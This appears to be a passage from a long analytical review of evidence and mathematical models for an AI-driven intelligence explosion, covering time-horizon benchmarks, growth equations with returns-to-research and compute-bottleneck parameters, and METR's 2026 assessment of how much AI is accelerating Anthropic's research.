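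The new tasks partly answer Witkin's older complaint, in *Against the METR graph*, that the original tasks were too artificial to show much about real work and that the sample of people who set the human times was small and biased. A computer could score every original task, few involved a scarce resource, and none required working with other agents. METR accepts many of these limits. It compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, agents succeeded on only 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours in October 2026.

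### How fast the horizon doubles

From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Doubling times estimated mainly from recent models are shorter, and Newsroom America reports one of four months. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the AI systems had not changed.

Extending a trend can be a sensible way to forecast, but the choice of which period's trend to extend can make the forecast wrong within weeks. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a range from 15 hours (20th percentile) to 40 hours (80th percentile). By early March, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she thought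 her forecast was much too low.

Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, left open whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. The scale itself could produce such an artefact. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly increased between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The leading models passed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons would have risen rapidly then even if the models had improved at a steady rate. This can't explain the rapid growth above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rose much more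 regularly.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. The index can therefore compare two models evaluated on different benchmarks, if other models link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, like IQ points. Epoch scores GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167.

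That is a rise of about 16 points a year. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), compares Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 with 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and versions of the index, so the gap is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

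Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the recent estimates from METR's tasks. The rule was fitted to models that appear in both data sets, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. If developers concentrate on skills that are easy to test, both measures will rise faster than the models' general ability.

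A straight line on Epoch's index doesn't show that AI is improving at a constant speed, because the distance between scores of 150 and 160 depends on Epoch's statistical model. Chalmers conceded the same rescaling problem for measures of intelligence.

### From sixteen hours to a working month

Someone who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Getting from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. Getting there from 4 hours, roughly the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, takes about 5.4.

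| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 38 months |

Counting from spring 2026, these dates run from early 2027 to mid-2029. They all assume that the trend continues and that the starting values are right, but the uncertainty about the starting values is large. If an estimate near 16 hours has an interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, that interval covers more doublings than it would take to get from 16 hours to a 50% horizon of one month.

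An AI system with a 167-hour horizon might still be unable to replace a researcher for a month. METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a definite measure of success, while choosing what to research has neither. But a system that could do a month of well-specified engineering work would change how companies do research, even if people chose all the projects.

### Why an explosion needs more than a trend

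All the dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. An intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to shrink as AI systems take over the research, so forecasting one means predicting that the trend will bend upward. Extending the present trend can't support that prediction, however well the trend fits past data.

Suppose the 50% horizon now doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would go from 16 hours to 167 in about 12 months, compared with 14 if the doubling time stayed at four months. METR's present confidence intervals are too wide to detect that difference. Ten doublings would take 26 months instead of 40. By month 40 the accelerating curve would reach infinity, while the steady one would have grown about a thousandfold. A forecaster could therefore have excellent data on the next year and still not know which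 curve AI was following.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The shorter doubling times since then could be the start of faster-than-exponential growth, but they could also result from developers' large increase in spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Such spending can grow very fast from a small base for a few years, then slow once it takes up a large part of the budget.

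A forecaster choosing between these explanations needs to know how much of the acceleration came from AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to estimate this for one company. According to Naam's summary of the evidence, Anthropic's internal index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, and METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by the end of that period. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Even if METR is right about the cause, a forecaster needs a causal model to predict whether the next acceleration will be larger or smaller.

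## Mathematical models of self-improving AI research

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed building such a model by having each side of the debate write down, as a curve, how much ability an AI would gain from the work it put into improving itself. People could then compare the curves with history and discard those that did not fit.

He began with a simpler feedback loop, the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. In Fermi's pile the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged at once,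 the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the gain from each round.

Yudkowsky described three positions on AI. The first, which he called an intelligence fizzle, is that ability rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains ln(1,000), or 6.908 units. Reinvesting those units raises the total gain to only 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. The second, "combustion", is that AI joins a world economy that has reinvested its gains for decades and grown roughly exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually. The third, the explosion, is that an AI gets far more from reinvestment than people do, because people can't use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains. To support this view, he noted that evolution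 did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

These positions draw on search problems, economic history and evolution rather than AI research. Yudkowsky called his own summary of the evolutionary evidence incredibly oversimplified and doubted that anyone could work out when an explosion would occur. More recent models apply a returns curve to AI research itself.

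### The growth equation

Most of these models use a version of one equation. Let A be some measure of how good AI systems are. Then

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the rate at which A changes, and k sets the overall speed. The growth exponent p determines how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the rate, and growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and A reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity.

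The table shows what happens if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

| Growth exponent p | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 14 | 58 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 35 | 1,024 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 98 | infinite |

After one year, the highest value is only 18% above the lowest. An error of that size in measuring A could make it impossible to distinguish a process that is losing momentum from one that will reach infinity four years later. Forecasting from this equation therefore requires knowing p to within about a tenth.

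### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody can observe p directly, so modellers derive it from a theory of research. They usually start with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers can repeat each other's work and need coordinating. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41% more progress. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's main objection to the intelligence explosion is also that ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays constant, Jones's equation gives growth slower than exponential. In Jones's account, technology kept growing exponentially because the number of researchers grew too.

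AI changes this because better software provides more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computing power. With C units of computing power, the amount of research labour is

L = C × A

If efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

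If C stays constant, this is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. A therefore reaches infinity in finite time if λ > β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for the growing difficulty of the work.

Economists usually estimate λ and β together, as the ratio λ/β. In Jones's equation, if the number of researchers grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. This ratio is the returns parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. The conditions p > 1 and r > 1 are equivalent, since each holds exactly when λ exceeds β. This is hard to see in the literature because Ord uses r for the exponent in the growth equation, while Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses it for the returns to research.

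For example, if β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. If researchers duplicate more of each other's work, so that λ is 0.4, then r falls to 0.8 and p to 0.9, and the five-year result in the table above falls from 1,024 to 58. Estimating r is also not enough to determine the speed. If β is 0.25 and λ is 0.3, r is still 1.2, but p is 1.05 and the model takes 20 years to reach infinity instead of 10.

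In this version of the model, A is the number of AI researchers a computer can run, and their intelligence stays fixed. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But a model in which the number of equally able researchers goes to infinity can't show that they would solve problems that no human team could.

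### Estimates of the returns to research

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) used this framework to ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table applies this formula to a case where the first doubling takes a month.

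| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | about 30-fold improvement in 10 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 256-fold in 11 months |
| 1 | the same | about 4,000-fold in 12 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | infinite after 9 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | infinite after less than 3 months |

Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to reduce r eventually, so they do not mean the infinite results literally. Progress could still be fast for a while if r is below 1. They compare the 30-fold improvement, very roughly, to a year of progress at the 2025 pace, but it would come from systems that could already do all AI research. A regulator might therefore be concerned even if progress then slowed.

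To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. They measured software progress using studies of how much less computation newer systems need to match older ones. Training efficiency doubled every 9 to 16 months for image recognition, depending on the study, every 4 to 6 months for translation, and about every 8 months for language models (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months. They settled on a doubling time of about 6 months for AI software overall. They measured research effort mainly by the number of people in the field and concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts r above 1. For computer vision, where the data are best, Epoch AI had estimated an r of about 1.4.

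Published ranges for software and staff growth are compatible with values of r on both sides of the threshold of 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, which means a doubling every 8 to 12 months. If software for language models doubled every 5 months and staff every 12, r would be 2.4. If software took 14 months and staff 8, r would be less than 0.6. This calculation is rough, and the figures cover different years. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its range also straddles the threshold, with a lot of probability above 1, and it calls the measures of both research effort and results very imperfect.

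A more basic problem than miscounting researchers is that companies also bought far more computing power for experiments while the number of researchers was growing. If the extra computing power contributed to progress, an estimate that credits all the progress to researchers is too high for a case where the hardware stays the same.

### Whether computing power limits research

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how far research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so a company short of computing power can compensate by having more researchers design better experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other helps.

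Suppose labour and computing power start out equally important, and labour then grows a millionfold while computing power stays constant. Research effort grows about 250,000-fold if σ is 2, a thousandfold if σ is 1, and just under twofold if σ is 0.5. When σ is below 1, fixed computing power puts a ceiling on research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible because, if it held, human researchers alone could have produced an explosion.

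One estimate of σ is based on how the ratio of computing power to staff changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, the two are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, high enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible.

But AI models also grew enormously over those years. If researchers have to test their ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, the relevant input is the number of such experiments they can run, not the total amount of computation. Each such experiment became more expensive even though computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of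 zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much trust. The whole analysis has only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed it, which should not have happened if it were right. The second assumes that research took one-third as much computing power as training at every company in every year, a figure Whitfill and Wu took from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run stayed constant for a decade. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That ratio of research to training is 27 times the one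 Whitfill and Wu used, though the two may be based on different definitions of research.

Eth and Davidson think there are plausible ways around the bottleneck, because better algorithms have also reduced the compute needed to run experiments. But in Whitfill and Wu's second model, if a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for an experiment and for the final model by the same proportion, and the company uses the savings to train a larger final model, the number of full-size experiments it can run doesn't change. The bottleneck would ease if AI researchers learned more from small experiments, or if companies stopped making their largest models larger. Past data on human researchers can't show how much either would help.

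### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Eth and Davidson's model begins after AI has taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group made up largely of economists, instead asked whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating while people still do much of the work. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

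1. How much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns parameter r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. To relate efficiency to capabilities, they use Epoch's finding that a given proportional gain in efficiency adds about the same number of points to Epoch's capabilities index. Each additional point requires algorithms to be roughly 15% more efficient. With r at 1, the self-improvement loop therefore breaks even when each additional point raises the productivity of AI research by about 15%.

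Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies introduced coding agents. On that estimate, the loop is about 0.6 times as strong as a self-sustaining acceleration would require, so recent progress still depends on companies adding people and chips. They add that the 9% seems to be rising and that their model does not rule out such an acceleration in the near future.

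This conclusion is fragile. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year when every stage of development is included. With the highest figure and everything else unchanged, r would be about 2.1, the loop would break even at about 7% per point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If this added a lot to research effort, progress per unit of effort is lower than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues could not allow for this, because no company publishes how much of its research budget goes to running AI systems.

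If AI did all the research and computing power did not hold it back, a given percentage rise in efficiency would raise research effort by the same percentage, so the strength of the loop would equal r. In the calibration, r is 1, which is exactly the threshold between a fizzle and an explosion, so with these numbers the models can't predict which would happen.

Naam was more sceptical. He calculated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that 1.7 times would be enough. He argued that real AI research is much harder for AI systems than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal data for the first seven months of 2026, the tasks that its models completed without help 80% of the time would have taken a person only about 15 minutes. If the strength of the loop doubled every year, a gap of 1.7 times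 would close in about nine months, while a gap of 10 times would take more than three years. Naam expects AI to do research autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

Garicano and Imas estimated their own model. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This lowers the chance of an explosion but doesn't rule one out, since β only has to be smaller than λ. It is also compatible with METR's judgement that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, since AI could be adding research effort faster than ideas get harder to find.

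A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a system needs two processes but AI can improve only one, so the other becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model, so they think temporary growth spurts are likely. AI might also become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as fast at other work. Someone who measured only algorithmic progress could then report an intelligence explosion that hardly affected the rest of the economy.

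Most of the estimates so far also leave out the revenue and investment that more capable AI brings in, which pay for more chips and data. This feedback loop is slower than one that runs only through software, but it could keep progress accelerating when the software loop alone would die out.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the growth equation, growth is either exponential or slower, or else it reaches infinity at a finite date. In his paper of August 2026, Ord showed that this gap comes from the form of the equation. He replaced the power of A with a slightly different expression:

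dA/dt = A × log(A)

The growth rate of A is now log(A), which rises as A rises, so A grows faster than any exponential. Starting from 2, with time in years, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it remains finite at every date. Ord suggests that the combined output of AI researchers might follow this equation if each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learn a little from each other.

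Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and Ord would have treated this as a minor point if not for a second argument. In the growth equation, AI improves continuously, but a real AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time.

A continuous process with p equal to 2, k equal to 1 per year and a starting value of 2 reaches infinity after six months. If the improvement instead arrives once a year, with each generation adding the square of its own level, the values after the first four years are 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and the value remains finite in every later year. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time has to approach zero.

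The time per round also has to fall fast enough. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, and there is no singularity even if each round brings enormous gains. If each round takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's speed explosion, the total time is finite. The size of the gains then hardly matters, because adding 1 to A each round is enough for it to reach infinity in that time. Timing mattered in a similar way in Fermi's pile, where the reaction doubled in two minutes rather than a tenth of a second because a few neutrons were delayed.

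Ord thinks the generation time is highly unlikely to be able to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but the gains will soon run out if the model itself doesn't change. Improving the way companies train new models takes months, and replacing the machines that make chips can take decades. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI could keep shortening training runs, which would shorten the generation time, but they don't claim that this could continue forever.

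If generation time has a minimum and each round improves A by a constant percentage, an explosion would have several phases. Progress would at first be exponential, at the pace human researchers can sustain. As AI took over more of the work and shortened each round, growth would become faster than exponential. It would then become exponential again, at a higher rate set by the minimum generation time, and level off as AI approached some limit. A curve that goes to infinity might fit the second phase well but forecast the third badly.

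For most practical purposes, it matters little whether growth reaches a singularity, since a thousandfold improvement in a year would be just as dangerous if the curve stayed finite. Ord's result matters more for interpreting the evidence. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, the measure would stay finite at every date, though many people would think it was approaching a singularity. Ord also shows that without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity. An estimate of p above 1 over two years is some evidence of one, but it doesn't show what p will be later.

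The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon could in principle become infinite if an AI system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of tasks in METR's tests, but that system might still be unable to learn a new job as quickly as a person.

### What the models leave to measurement

These models do part of what Yudkowsky asked for. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion from software alone now has to claim that r is above 1 and that researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. A sceptic has to deny at least one of these claims. The models also show that the first unknown to investigate is how well researchers can substitute for computing power (σ), because if σ is well below 1, even an r of 3 would not produce a lasting acceleration on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. The shortest possible generation time then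 limits how fast the acceleration can become.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure some of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. Because that would be expensive, they add that companies could use AI labour in place of people, or ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If teams with many more AI researchers but no extra computing power progressed only slightly faster, that would be strong evidence against an explosion on existing hardware. Rapid progress under the same conditions would be evidence for one, but only within the range the experiment tested.

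Until someone runs such experiments, forecasters have to take the parameters from a few years of incomplete data about human researchers and apply them to laboratories where AI does the work. The parameters could change in either direction. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less of each other's work than people do, because copies can share what they know, which would raise λ. Progress at many times the present speed might also use up the easier ideas within months, which would matter more if β rises as they run out. In the example with β at 0.5, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 turned a fizzle into an explosion, and no existing data set measures λ that precisely even for people.

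## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Only a few companies have AI do much of their research, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on what those companies chose to publish. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that developed the time-horizon benchmark, examine its internal data to find out whether and by how much AI was speeding up AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

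METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took about two and a half full-time-equivalent staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency, code output and spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases, as thezvi notes in a commentary that quotes much of METR's text.

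METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The interval leaves out some reasonable ways of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that when METR made other analysis choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

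An error in the earlier scores could change the ratio substantially. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the ratio would be only 1.4. The earlier rate could also be accurate but unusually low. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies. A company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by adopting methods that others have already shown to work.

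The choice of models affects the result too. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi observes that with only the public models, one could still argue that capability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. The unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain, but nobody outside the company can test them independently.

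Overall, most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned that progress on messier tasks might not have accelerated as much. Choosing what to research is one of the messier tasks.

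METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and gains on the index had sometimes understated the models' growing effect on real work.

### Separating the acceleration from its cause

METR measured acceleration by comparing two periods. To attribute the acceleration to AI, it also had to compare what happened with what would have happened without better AI helping researchers, which nobody can observe.

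Growth in the computing power Anthropic used to train its models could explain the acceleration only if that growth had sped up, and METR was confident that it had not. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it should have added about the same number of points to the index each year.

The acceleration could also have come from extra staff, more computing power for experiments, better data and ideas that people had without AI's help. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but was very uncertain about this figure. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

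The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not the share of the research that AI did. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would have been 1.2, so that contribution would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The multiplier would be 1.2 if the rate had risen to 1.3 instead, and 2.1 if it had risen to 3. Anthropic's researchers already used AI before October 2025, so these figures cover only the additional help since then.

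The acceleration may also understate AI's contribution, because if ideas are getting harder to find, some of AI's work may have gone into preventing a slowdown. METR considered a marked acceleration surprising because, with diminishing returns and no faster growth in training compute, it would have required a remarkable rise in other research inputs.

Imas and Garicano found that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. According to Naam, the two economists also leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

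The disagreement may also depend partly on how one classifies spending on AI agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That is more than $150,000 over a working year of 250 days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day, or $1.75 million a year. An economist could count this spending as an increase in inputs, while METR could count the resulting progress as AI's contribution.

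The researchers needed both good models and the money to run many agents, so no measurement can determine what percentage of the result belongs to each. For forecasting, it is more useful to ask how much progress would slow if a company kept its budget but had to use last year's models. A company could test this by randomly assigning some teams to older models for a few months, though it would lose some progress.

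### Anthropic's estimate of its own speed-up

In August 2026 Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that its central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

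KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading, went further and said that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

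According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times by September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. This is compatible with METR's November figure of about two, which covers acceleration from every cause. If AI supplied 80% of that acceleration, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.7. A company could therefore be progressing twice as fast as before even though AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

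A rule needs a definite threshold, but the difference between a factor of 1.97 and a factor of 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, so "not yet by a factor of 2" offers little reassurance. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, responded to METR on 5 November. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up within weeks. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

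### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research AI carries out, on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at this level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached full autonomy in any area. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of relying on AI to evaluate work that AI produced.

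Suppose the 26% of the work that AI leads used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none. If people did the rest no faster, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about one and a half times as fast. Most of a doubling would therefore have to come from AI helping people with work they still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

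Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data to conclude that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. Extrapolations of the index depend on the choice of curve, though. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-curve through the same points passes 95% around March 2027. The two endpoints aren't enough to determine which curve is right. Neither curve allows for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to automate, and even 100% at AL4 would leave people overseeing everything.

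OpenAI instead compares the amount of work done by agents and people. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research organisation recorded 3.1 workdays by agents for every eight hours of human work, whereas in June the agents had still done less than people. An agent's workday may not be worth as much as a person's, and agents rarely did high-level planning. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI pointed out that researchers had received more computing power while also making more use of its coding agent, Codex. It is therefore unclear from this figure how much the agents contributed.

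In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined work that would take a skilled researcher several days. But Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

The amount of code written is an even weaker measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

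### What researchers believe about their own speed

People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a randomised controlled trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took them 19% longer when they used AI, but they believed it had made them faster.

The trial used tools from early 2025, so its result is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses newer data on how AI accelerates software developers. But the trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Someone who watches an agent write code quickly will remember the speed, but may forget how long they spent finding a mistake in the code.

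In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

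The later polls produced much larger estimates. In October, Anthropic employees said in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

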